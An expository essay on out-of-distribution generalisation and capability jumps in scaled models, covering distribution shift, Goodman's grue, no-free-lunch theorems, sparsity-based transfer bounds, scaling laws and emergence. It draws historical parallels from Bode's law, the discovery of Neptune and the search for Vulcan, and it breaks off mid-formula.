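# Out-of-distribution generalisation and capability jumps in scaled models

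## What it means to generalise beyond the data, and what counts as a jump

Machine learning means fitting a mathematical function, the model, to a set of examples and then using it on new inputs. A model generalises if it answers those new inputs correctly. When they come from the same source as the training examples, testing the model on examples held back from training gives a fair estimate of how well it will do. Much less is known about how it will do on other inputs. Some models still work on inputs very different from their training data, while others fail on inputs that differ only slightly. A related puzzle is that some abilities are absent in small models and present in larger ones, with little gradual improvement in between.

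Out-of-distribution generalisation and capability jumps raise the same question of whether a system's behaviour over one range of inputs, sizes or years predicts its behaviour over the next.

### Training data and unfamiliar inputs

The *training distribution* is the range of examples a model learns from, together with how often each kind occurs. The *test distribution* describes in the same way the inputs on which somebody later checks or uses the model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, puts the difficulty into one line. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the distribution in use, and R for the average error of a model f. Then

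R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

A test on held-out examples measures R_P. Δ is the added risk when the distribution changes from P to Q. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* is correct behaviour on inputs that the training distribution produces very rarely or never, and a model that generalises in this way has a small Δ.

The mildest form of novelty is a change in the proportions of familiar kinds of input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Suppose its training set did include some night images, 5 per cent of the total, and the model misreads 2 per cent of day images and 30 per cent of night images. Its average error on the training mix is 3.4 per cent. If it is then used in a vehicle that drives mostly at night, where 95 per cent of images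 are dark, its average error rises to 28.6 per cent, though the model and the kinds of image are the same. This rise could be predicted by measuring the two error rates separately and weighting them by the new proportions.

New combinations of familiar parts are harder. Zhao's example is addition modulo 5, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 5. The training set has three sums: 1 + 2 gives 3, 1 + 4 gives 0, and 3 + 4 gives 2. The model is then given 2 + 4, a pair that isn't in the training set, although both numbers are. A lookup table of the three sums and the rule of addition both fit the training set perfectly, but only the rule gives a sensible answer for the new pair, which is 1. If a researcher draws the training pairs at random from the full table, however, the remaining pairs come from the same distribution, as Zhao points out. They are OOD when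 the omission is systematic, for instance when no training sum begins with 2.

Some inputs lie outside everything in the training set. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard test with fixed data and scoring) for models that predict exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere. It includes a test on temperatures beyond the training range, as well as tests on new periods and new places. The paper measured how easily a classifier can tell the new inputs from the old, and separately how much the error grows after correcting for that difference. The two measures ranked the tests differently. For evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants give off, the error grew markedly for new temperatures and new periods and less for new places. So how different the inputs are from the training data is an unreliable guide to how badly a model will do on them.

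Part of the reason is that the right answers can change along with the inputs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2025 survey, defines *covariate shift* as a change in the inputs, P(X), while the relation of answer to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Under *concept shift*, the relation itself changes. For example, if a parliament lowers a speed limit, a model trained on the old law will keep giving the old limit, however good it is at the original task.

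Even when the relation does hold, data alone cannot guarantee success outside their range, and Zhao gives a short proof. Take a region of inputs that the training distribution never reaches. Two worlds can produce the same training data but have opposite right answers in that region. A learner would produce the same model in both worlds, and that model must be wrong in at least one. When models do succeed in such a region, it is because the training and test worlds share some regularity and the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well, happened to favour it.

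### How a language model learns

Most of the argument about sudden abilities concerns language models, programs that predict how a text continues. A language model takes in text as *tokens*, short pieces such as a common word, a fragment of a word or a digit. Its *parameters* are the numbers, often many billions, that determine what it computes. They start out random. Training then adjusts them to make the model more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Programmers choose the training procedure, and the procedure sets the parameters' values.

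*Loss* is the average error that training reduces. For a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the whole text. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 1/10 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that comparisons between companies are not very reliable, because different datasets and different ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores. Comparisons within one company are more useful. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the loss on the company's internal code fell from about 0.99 for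 GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to below 0.8 for its recent models.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several *attention heads*. At every position in the text, an attention head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on a weighted mixture of the information stored at those tokens. In "Anna lent Ben the book because she", a head at "she" might put most of its weight on "Anna". The model learns how to assign these weights during training.

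Training usually comes in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous and varied body of text. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, some procedure scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. As Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, though that is the stage where models learn much of how to solve science problems and write code.

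### Scaling laws

Larger models tend to reach a lower loss, and the fall is regular enough to write down. A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of model size, data or computing power. For size alone, its simplest form is

L(N) = L0 + a·N^(−b)

where N is the number of parameters and L0 is a floor, the loss that remains at any size because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit a and b, and the floor too, to the losses they have measured. Here is an invented case with L0 = 1.7, a = 200 and b = 0.3:

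| Parameters | Distance above the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 1.80 |

Each tenfold increase in size halves the distance to the floor, because 10^(−0.3) is about one half. A team that had trained only the first three models could have predicted the fourth model's loss, because the loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.20, so the next fall should be 0.10. If measurement error had put the third loss at 1.92, the same reasoning would have given 1.84 for the fourth model and 1.77 for the floor. An error of 0.02 in the third loss would therefore have caused an error of about 0.07 in the estimated floor, which nobody can observe directly. OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the drawbacks of perplexity as a measure of progress.

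Scaling laws in actual use also include the amount of data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with D for the number of training tokens and E for the floor. The law goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla. It yielded a rule of thumb: about 20 training tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed computing budget. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the underlying data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. The rule of thumb has proved sturdier than the constants. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that one could count the models' parameters in three ways,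 up to 15.2 per cent apart, and arrived at roughly 20 with each of them.

Such a curve can fit the known range closely without being accurate beyond it. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a new one on a large collection of training runs. The Chinchilla formula's error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. The new formula cut the error inside the range by nearly half but did hardly better than Chinchilla far outside it. With a different selection of runs for the fit, however, the new formula's error far outside the range was only about a sixth of Chinchilla's.

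Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict performance on individual tasks, because loss is an average over every kind of token. CSET notes that loss falls smoothly, while performance on individual tasks changes less evenly. Researchers call an ability *emergent* when smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

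### Three meanings of "jump"

People use "jump" for a sudden change during one training run, across models of increasing size, or over calendar years. A capability can jump in one of these senses without jumping in the others.

*Abrupt learning* is a sharp improvement within a short stretch of one training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for it in Pythia, a family of language models whose makers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each from different random starting points. One task was to continue a repeating sequence of numbers, where the right next token was a 9. Within a run, the probability of the 9 stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a moment that varied from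 run to run. Some runs of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, so comparing the finished models at those two sizes shows no jump in the success rate. The ability was not new to the field either, since the much larger GPT-3 could already pick up a task from a few examples in 2020. A model tested halfway through training may still gain an ability abruptly later, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that such tests offer limited assurance about the finished model.

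Scores can jump across model sizes even when no model learns abruptly. A task might need at least a billion parameters because smaller networks lack the capacity for it. Every smaller model would finish training with a score of 0 per cent, while every larger one would improve evenly throughout training and finish at 90. Final scores plotted against size would jump at a billion parameters, but scores within each training run would not. The state of the art may not change either. If researchers trained these models in 2026, somebody else's ten-billion-parameter model might already have been able to do the task in 2023.

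A jump in calendar time needs neither of these. Suppose, under the same invented scaling law, that the world's largest model has a billion parameters and that this record size doubles every year. Then one company trains a model with 100 billion parameters. The best loss drops from 2.10 to 1.80 in a single release, which would have taken nearly seven years at the old pace. This is a *discontinuity*, meaning progress in one step that would have taken many years at the previous rate. Every model still lies on the same smooth curve of loss against size, and the loss may have fallen just as smoothly during the new model's training run.

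Progress can also speed up, without a discontinuity, while pretraining loss barely changes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing pretraining loss. The timing is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning.

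The choice of score can also make gradual change look abrupt on any of these axes. Zhao describes a model whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question of a test. Its accuracy may still be zero if one wrong answer to each question remains slightly more probable. A small further rise in the probability of the right answers would then bring accuracy to 100%.

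## Cats, dogs and one red pixel: why the data do not settle the extrapolation

Suppose a neural network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. By accident, every training photograph has a red pixel in its top-left corner. The network becomes very accurate, and then somebody gives it a photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow. Nobody seriously expects the network to fail, but explaining why it shouldn't is surprisingly hard. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) use this example to look for an explanation in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

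Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The network should learn the plain rule, x. It might instead have learned the switching rule, x XOR y, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Photograph | Plain rule (x) | Switching rule (x XOR y) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | dog | dog |
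| Cat, yellow pixel | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | dog | cat |

The two rules agree on every training photograph but disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel. Held-out photographs from the same collection can't distinguish them, however many there are, because their corner pixels are red too. The switching rule is also nearly as easy for a network to represent as the plain one. If the network gets the yellow-pixel photographs right, its inductive bias must be the reason.

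### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1946 and later gave it its best-known form, with emeralds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives his definition of *grue*, which depends on a chosen future time t. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also grue. These observations therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for any emerald first examined after t.

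Goodman argued that a preference for simpler hypotheses does not rule out "grue", because simplicity depends on the vocabulary. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition includes a date. But suppose *bleen* means blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem contrived to them. The two vocabularies are logically symmetrical, so logic alone does not make either one simpler.

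Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. People have made many more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so they keep using "green". This is a plausible account of human habits, but it helps little with the photographs, because a network that receives raw pixels has no record of past predictions in either vocabulary.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, a group of results from the 1990s, show that the problem is general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose a learner knows whether each of six kinds is tasty and must guess the other two. There are four possible answers for those two. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right about both kinds in one case, about only one kind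 in two cases, and about neither in the last. Every possible learner therefore has an average error of 1/2 over the four cases, the same as tossing a coin.

The average treats all four cases as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the six known kinds then carry no information about the other two. They think the theorem still shows that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must have an inductive bias.

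David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he argues that a learner's success depends on how well it is aligned with the problems that actually occur. He applies this even to cross-validation, the practice of comparing several learners on held-out data and keeping the best. Averaged over all conceivable problems, keeping the worst would do just as well. Trusting held-out tests therefore requires an assumption about the world, though hardly anybody disputes it.

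These theorems count only errors on inputs outside the training set. In *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, a note written in 1999, Baxter (2019) argued that one of the main theorems in effect requires training and test inputs that never overlap. He compared this to training a network on handwritten characters and then testing it on face recognition. He therefore considered the theorem a poor model of ordinary generalisation, but OOD generalisation does concern inputs that never occurred in training.

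*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives an optimistic answer. It measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Almost all conceivable datasets are noise that no short program can produce, whereas real datasets compress well. Neural networks seem to be biased towards simplicity too. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short formulas than to complicated ones, and even language models with random, untrained parameters gave higher probability to simple sequences. This helps to explain why learning works at all, but it helps less with the red pixel, where the wrong rule is only one operation longer than the right one. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so Goodman could repeat his objection.

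### Where classical learning theory stops

In the 1980s Leslie Valiant, and later Blumer and colleagues, worked out when a learner can be confident about new examples. They assumed that the true rule belongs to a given class of rules. If the training set is large enough, with high probability every rule in the class that fits all the training examples will have an error of at most ε on new examples from the same distribution.

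The number of examples needed grows with the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the rules can attach every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "yes if the temperature is above c" have a VC dimension of 1. A single temperature can get either answer, depending on c, but with two temperatures, no choice of c gives yes to the lower and no to the higher.

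This theorem holds for the cats and dogs, but it does not help us choose between the two rules. Photographs with yellow pixels have probability zero in the training distribution, so both rules have zero error on that distribution and the theorem covers both. It does not apply to any other distribution, where one of the rules may be wrong every time.

Aaronson and colleagues first try a modest fix that accounts for how rare the new inputs were in training. Suppose 1 per cent of photographs had a yellow pixel in training, compared with 50 per cent in later use. A mistake that affects only those photographs is then 50 times rarer in training than in use, so the same guarantee needs roughly 50 times as many examples. If no training photograph can have a yellow pixel, no number of examples is enough.

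### Sparse rules

Their main proposal treats each input as a list of n separate features. A rule is *k-sparse* if its answer depends on at most k of them. To model grue, they describe each gem by two features, the time and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses one feature. The grue version uses both, because it also depends on the time. A preference for sparse rules would favour the first rule. This is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Scientists also apply it to laws of nature, with mixed success.

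Suppose the true rule is k-sparse and the learner considers only k-sparse rules. The theorem then asks for

m = Õ((d + k log n) / ε)

training examples. Here m is the number of examples and ε is the error rate one is willing to accept. The letter d stands for an upper bound on the VC dimension of the rules available once the k features are fixed. Õ means "in proportion to, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors". One of the omitted factors depends on δ, the small probability that the training sample happens to be misleading.

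The term k log n arises because the learner does not know in advance which k features matter. There are at most n^k ways to pick them, and the logarithm of n^k is k log n. With k = 5 and natural logarithms, the term is 5 × 6.9, or about 35, for a thousand features. For a million features, as in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with one number per pixel, it is 5 × 13.8, or about 69. If d is 10 and ε is 0.01, the whole expression rises from about 4,450 to about 7,900, so a thousand times as many features require less than twice as many examples.

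With that many examples, every k-sparse rule that fits them all has, with high probability, an error of at most ε on the training distribution. The same bound holds on any test distribution in which the features used by the true rule f or the learned rule h, at most 2k in total, have the same joint distribution as in training. This means that the same combinations of values occur equally often. All other features may change in any way, including to values that never occurred in training. The bound carries over because whether h and f agree on an input depends only on the features they use. If the joint distribution of those features is unchanged, h and f disagree exactly as often as in training, and the classical theorem already limits how often that is. If the new distribution of those features overlaps only partly with the old one, the guarantee still holds but requires more examples, as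 in the calculation with 1 per cent of yellow pixels.

The condition must include the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true rule f, as the switching rule shows. The true rule uses only the animal, and cats and dogs may be just as common in the new photographs as in the old. A condition on the features of f alone would then be met, yet the switching rule would get every yellow photograph wrong. The theorem avoids this because its condition also covers the pixel, which the switching rule uses and which has changed.

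So the theorem does not determine which of the two rules the learner adopts. If k is 1, the learner cannot consider the switching rule. If k is 2, both rules are available and fit the data, but the theorem's guarantee for yellow pixels covers only the plain rule. Since nobody tells a learner the right k, the explanation works only if the learner uses as few features as it can.

The approach still improves on earlier work. In 2006 and 2010 Ben-David and colleagues bounded the error on a new distribution by the error on the old one plus, among other things, a *discrepancy* term, which measures how well rules from the learner's class can distinguish the two distributions. The rule "is the top-left pixel yellow?" distinguishes them perfectly, so the discrepancy is as large as it can be and the bound allows an error of 100 per cent. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the distributions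 only on the features that the two rules use.

The result also extends to cases where no rule is perfect. If the relevant features keep their distribution, the error on the test distribution is at most opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest training error that any rule in the class can reach and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error that a single rule can reach. Under concept shift, when the right answers change, no single rule does well on both distributions, so λ is large and the guarantee is weak.

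### Which features?

The argument so far takes the list of features for granted, and Goodman's objection applies to that list. Someone could describe each photograph by the two features "x XOR y" and y. The switching rule would then use one feature, and the plain rule would use two. Aaronson and colleagues reply that a learner receives information about the world through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and hearing, but they accept that a dataset's coordinates are often arbitrary. The first layer of a neural network also mixes its inputs, so a rule that depends on one coordinate before mixing may depend on hundreds afterwards.

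For such cases they replace features with directions. For example, the rule "switch off the heating if the temperatures in the kitchen and the hall add up to more than 40 degrees" uses two features, but only their sum matters, and that sum corresponds to a single direction in the space of inputs. A *k-subspace junta* is a rule of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where x is now the full list of n features, W is a k × n table of numbers that reduces them to k weighted sums, and g turns those sums into an answer. The condition for transfer is the same as before, except that the weighted sums used by f and h must keep their joint distribution. A k-subspace junta remains one when the coordinates are rotated, so this answers the objection for any change of vocabulary that only mixes features linearly.

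The answer requires far more examples, because the number needed now grows with kn instead of k log n. For k = 5 and a million features, that is 5 million rather than 69, and the paper shows that growth in proportion to n is unavoidable. The function g must also be restricted, because if it can oscillate freely, the VC dimension can be infinite, and then no finite number of examples is enough.

The answer is also incomplete, as the red pixel example shows. The sum x + y can be 0, 1 or 2, and the switching rule answers "dog" exactly when the sum is 1. If g may answer "dog" in a middle band and "cat" on both sides of it, the switching rule depends on one direction, just as the plain rule does, so counting directions no longer separates them. Allowing only functions g with a single threshold would exclude the switching rule, but that restriction would be a further inductive bias and would need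 its own defence.

### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tested the idea on data from the 2024 American Community Survey by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on Californians and tested on other Californians and on 58,797 Texans. Each person was a row of 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the features in the standard version of this task. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns to get a probability. It had a penalty that pushes weights to zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer columns in use. The accuracies below are averages over five runs, with high earners and low earners counting equally as groups.

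| Columns in use | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of columns rises from 102 to 702, accuracy hardly changes in California but falls by more than nine points in Texas. This is a milder case of the red pixel problem in real data. Models that look equally good on held-out data differ widely elsewhere, and here the sparser one does better. Part of the fall may come from how the researchers prepared the data. If a category occurred only in California, they set its column to zero for every Texan, so a model with many columns may have given weight to some that carry no information in Texas. They also compared the two states one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns combinations of columns, and nobody knows which features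 the true rule uses. They therefore describe the result as an association.

The penalty also matters because it made the models sparse by design. Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The theorem does not imply that gradient descent ends at a sparse rule, and Aaronson and colleagues list finding explicit algorithms that recover the relevant subspace as an open problem. The simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues measured is some evidence that networks tend towards sparse rules, and other researchers have looked for such preferences inside trained networks, including one that learns modular addition. But simplicity is different from sparsity, since a short program can use many features and a rule with few features can be complicated. The theorem therefore explains why a network would cope with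 the yellow pixel if it had learned a sparse rule, but does not show whether it has learned one.

### One OOD test and the next

The practical alternative is to try the model on some unfamiliar data and see. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked how much one such test reveals about another. They used two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, and a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on seven others. Guessing gives 50 per cent. These are the average scores of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions:

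| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source as training) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI (many genres of speech and writing) | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS (misleading near-paraphrases) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT is 16 points ahead of OLMo2 on SciTail, but on PAWS it does no better than guessing and OLMo2 is 20 points ahead. Someone who saw only the MNLI scores would conclude that both models generalise well, and about equally well.

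Scores on different test sets tend to rise together during fine-tuning, but this may only reflect the model's general improvement at the task. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues recorded the score on the training task and on each OOD set at many points during fine-tuning. They then fitted a curve that predicts each OOD score from the training-task score, and kept the difference between the actual and the predicted score. If the curve predicts 80 per cent and the model gets 83, the difference is +3. Finally, they checked whether these differences rise and fall together for each pair of test sets, as they should if OOD generalisation were a single quality that a model has more or less of.

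They found no such pattern. The differences moved together for some pairs and in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could do either, depending on the model. Larger models did not show stronger agreement. The study covers one task and no model above 32 billion parameters, and the researchers could not establish whether some of the test sets were in the models' pretraining data.

The sparsity theorem suggests a reason for this disorder. Under it, a learned rule transfers to the test distributions that leave the features it uses undisturbed. Two models with equal scores on the training task may use different features, so two test sets may disturb the same features used by one model but different features used by the other. Boglioni and colleagues did not examine which features their models used, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

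## Newton's gravitation and Bode's law: two simple rules with different fates

By 1800 astronomers had two simple rules about the planets. The Titius–Bode rule gave their distances from the Sun, and Newton's law of gravitation gave the force that keeps them in orbit. Both fitted the known planets well and had passed a test on a new case. In 1846 astronomers used Newton's law to find Neptune, which was much closer to the Sun than the Titius–Bode rule predicted.

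### A formula for the distances

Johann Daniel Titius put forward the rule in 1766, in a book he had translated, and the astronomer Johann Elert Bode promoted it so keenly that most people call it Bode's law. It reads

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

Here a is a planet's mean distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's mean distance. Venus has n = 0, and n rises by one with each step outward. Mercury has n = −∞, which makes the second term zero.

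| Body | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.56 | +5% |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | +2% |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |

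Titius knew only six of these bodies. Uranus was then discovered within 0.4 AU of the next distance in the series. If it could have been anywhere between 12 and 40 AU, the probability of a match that close would have been about 1 in 35. Twenty years later Ceres, the largest asteroid, filled the gap between Mars and Jupiter. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) recounts how astronomers treated the formula as a working tool after these two successes.

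Mercury, at the other end of the table, was a warning sign. One step inward from Venus should be n = −1, which gives 0.55 AU, over 40 per cent too far out. The rule fits Mercury only because it makes an exception for that planet and uses n = −∞.

Statisticians have since disagreed about whether the fit was luck. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1998) reviews the attempts to find out. One analysis found the distances 300 to 700 times more probable if the law was real than if it was an accident. A second used the same method but assumed that the gaps between planets would widen outward even by accident, which reduced the ratio to 8 to 5. A third brought it to about 1. Hayes and Tremaine also generated random planetary systems, discarded the unstable ones, and found that the rest fitted laws of this type about as well as our own system does. Planets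 that orbit too close together disturb each other, so the stable systems tend to have gaps that widen outward. This tendency is real, and *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications for the search* (2020) finds signs of it around other stars too, but it is much looser than Bode's formula.

### Newton's law beyond Kepler's planets

According to the law that Isaac Newton published in 1687, any two bodies attract each other with a force

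F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant of nature. Newton started from Johannes Kepler's description of six planetary orbits, and in particular from the finding that the square of a planet's period T grows as the cube of its mean distance R. A body on a circular orbit accelerates towards the centre at 4π²R/T². If T² = kR³, where k is a constant, that acceleration is 4π²/(kR²), so it falls off with the square of the distance.

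Strictly, this holds only at the distances where the six planets are. The philosopher Howard Stein asked what evidence Newton had against a law that matches his own near those orbits and behaves wildly everywhere else, a problem similar to Goodman's "grue". Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, reply that each planet is a separate measurement of one quantity, the strength of the Sun's pull. For example, each of the six orbits, adjusted by the inverse square, gives an estimate of how fast a body at 7 AU, where there is no planet, would accelerate towards the Sun. The estimates range from 0.8055 AU per year squared, from Venus, to 0.8120, from Saturn. A wilder law loses this agreement and offers nothing comparable in return. I think this is a good reason to prefer Newton's law, though Goodman could still point out that it isn't a proof.

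The law also worked on things that Kepler had not described. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, so the acceleration due to the Earth's gravity there should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than the 9.8 metres per second squared at the surface. The result, 0.0027 metres per second squared, matches the figure calculated from the size and period of the Moon's orbit. The law also explains the tides. The Moon pulls the near side of the Earth harder than the centre, and the centre harder than the far side, so the oceans bulge on both sides. As the Earth turns, most coasts pass through both bulges and have two high tides a day.

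Comets tested the law over a much wider range of distances. Each planet's distance from the Sun varies little, whereas Halley's comet travels between about 0.6 and 35 AU from it. Edmond Halley worked out in 1705 that the comet returns roughly every 76 years. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and his predicted date for its 1759 return was off by about a month.

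### How Bode's law helped to find Neptune

By the 1840s Uranus was drifting away from its predicted path. Astronomers considered bad old observations, a collision with a comet, a resisting medium and an unseen heavy moon, but ruled out each one from the data. The remaining explanations were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge both assumed there was a planet and used the drift to calculate its position.

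The drift alone could not determine the unseen planet's orbit, because a heavy planet far away pulls on Uranus much as a lighter one does from nearby. Both men therefore started with the distance Bode's law gives, about 38 AU, and adjusted it afterwards. Le Verrier's prediction reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846, and Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, found the planet that night. It was 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree, from the predicted longitude, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017).

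The orbits were much less accurate than the position, as the figures that Krajnović collects make plain:

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Distance in 1846 (AU) | 33 | 32 | about 30 |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (millionths of the Sun's) | 110 | 150 | 51.5 |

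Both men started too far out, so they ended with a planet two or three times too heavy on an orbit that was too large and too elongated. The errors partly cancelled because the elongation brought the predicted planet closest to the Sun, and so closest to the real planet, in the decades when Neptune was disturbing Uranus most. Le Verrier's planet would have been 40 AU from the Sun on the far side of its orbit, much farther than Neptune ever gets.

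Newton's law and a century and a half of observations of Uranus fixed the direction in which to look for Neptune, and the wrong assumption mostly caused errors in quantities that the search did not need. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce was therefore too harsh when he called the discovery a "happy accident". But a search planned for 1930 from the same predicted orbit would have been aimed far from the planet.

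### Vulcan

In 1859 Le Verrier announced a similar discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should turn it by 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but he found another 38 that he could not explain (Sheehan and Misch, 2016, *A special centennial*). Simon Newcomb later corrected the excess to 43, a rate at which a full extra turn would take three million years.

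Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. At first he favoured a ring of small bodies, because a single planet would have been bright enough to notice during an eclipse. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him about a dark spot he had seen crossing the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him in person, was convinced, and calculated an orbit for the new planet, Vulcan.

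Nobody saw the proposed planet Vulcan at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 or 1869. In 1878 two experienced American observers each reported unknown objects near the eclipsed Sun, but the positions they gave were so different that, if both were right, there had to be four planets. A rival argued that one of them had seen two familiar stars, and most astronomers came to agree. In 1908, photographs taken by an expedition from California's Lick Observatory showed 300 stars around the Sun, all of them already known.

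Asaph Hall had meanwhile tried changing the law. Newton had proved that if a planet's perihelion advances by p degrees per revolution, a force that varies as a power of the distance must have the exponent

γ = (360 / (360 + p))² − 3

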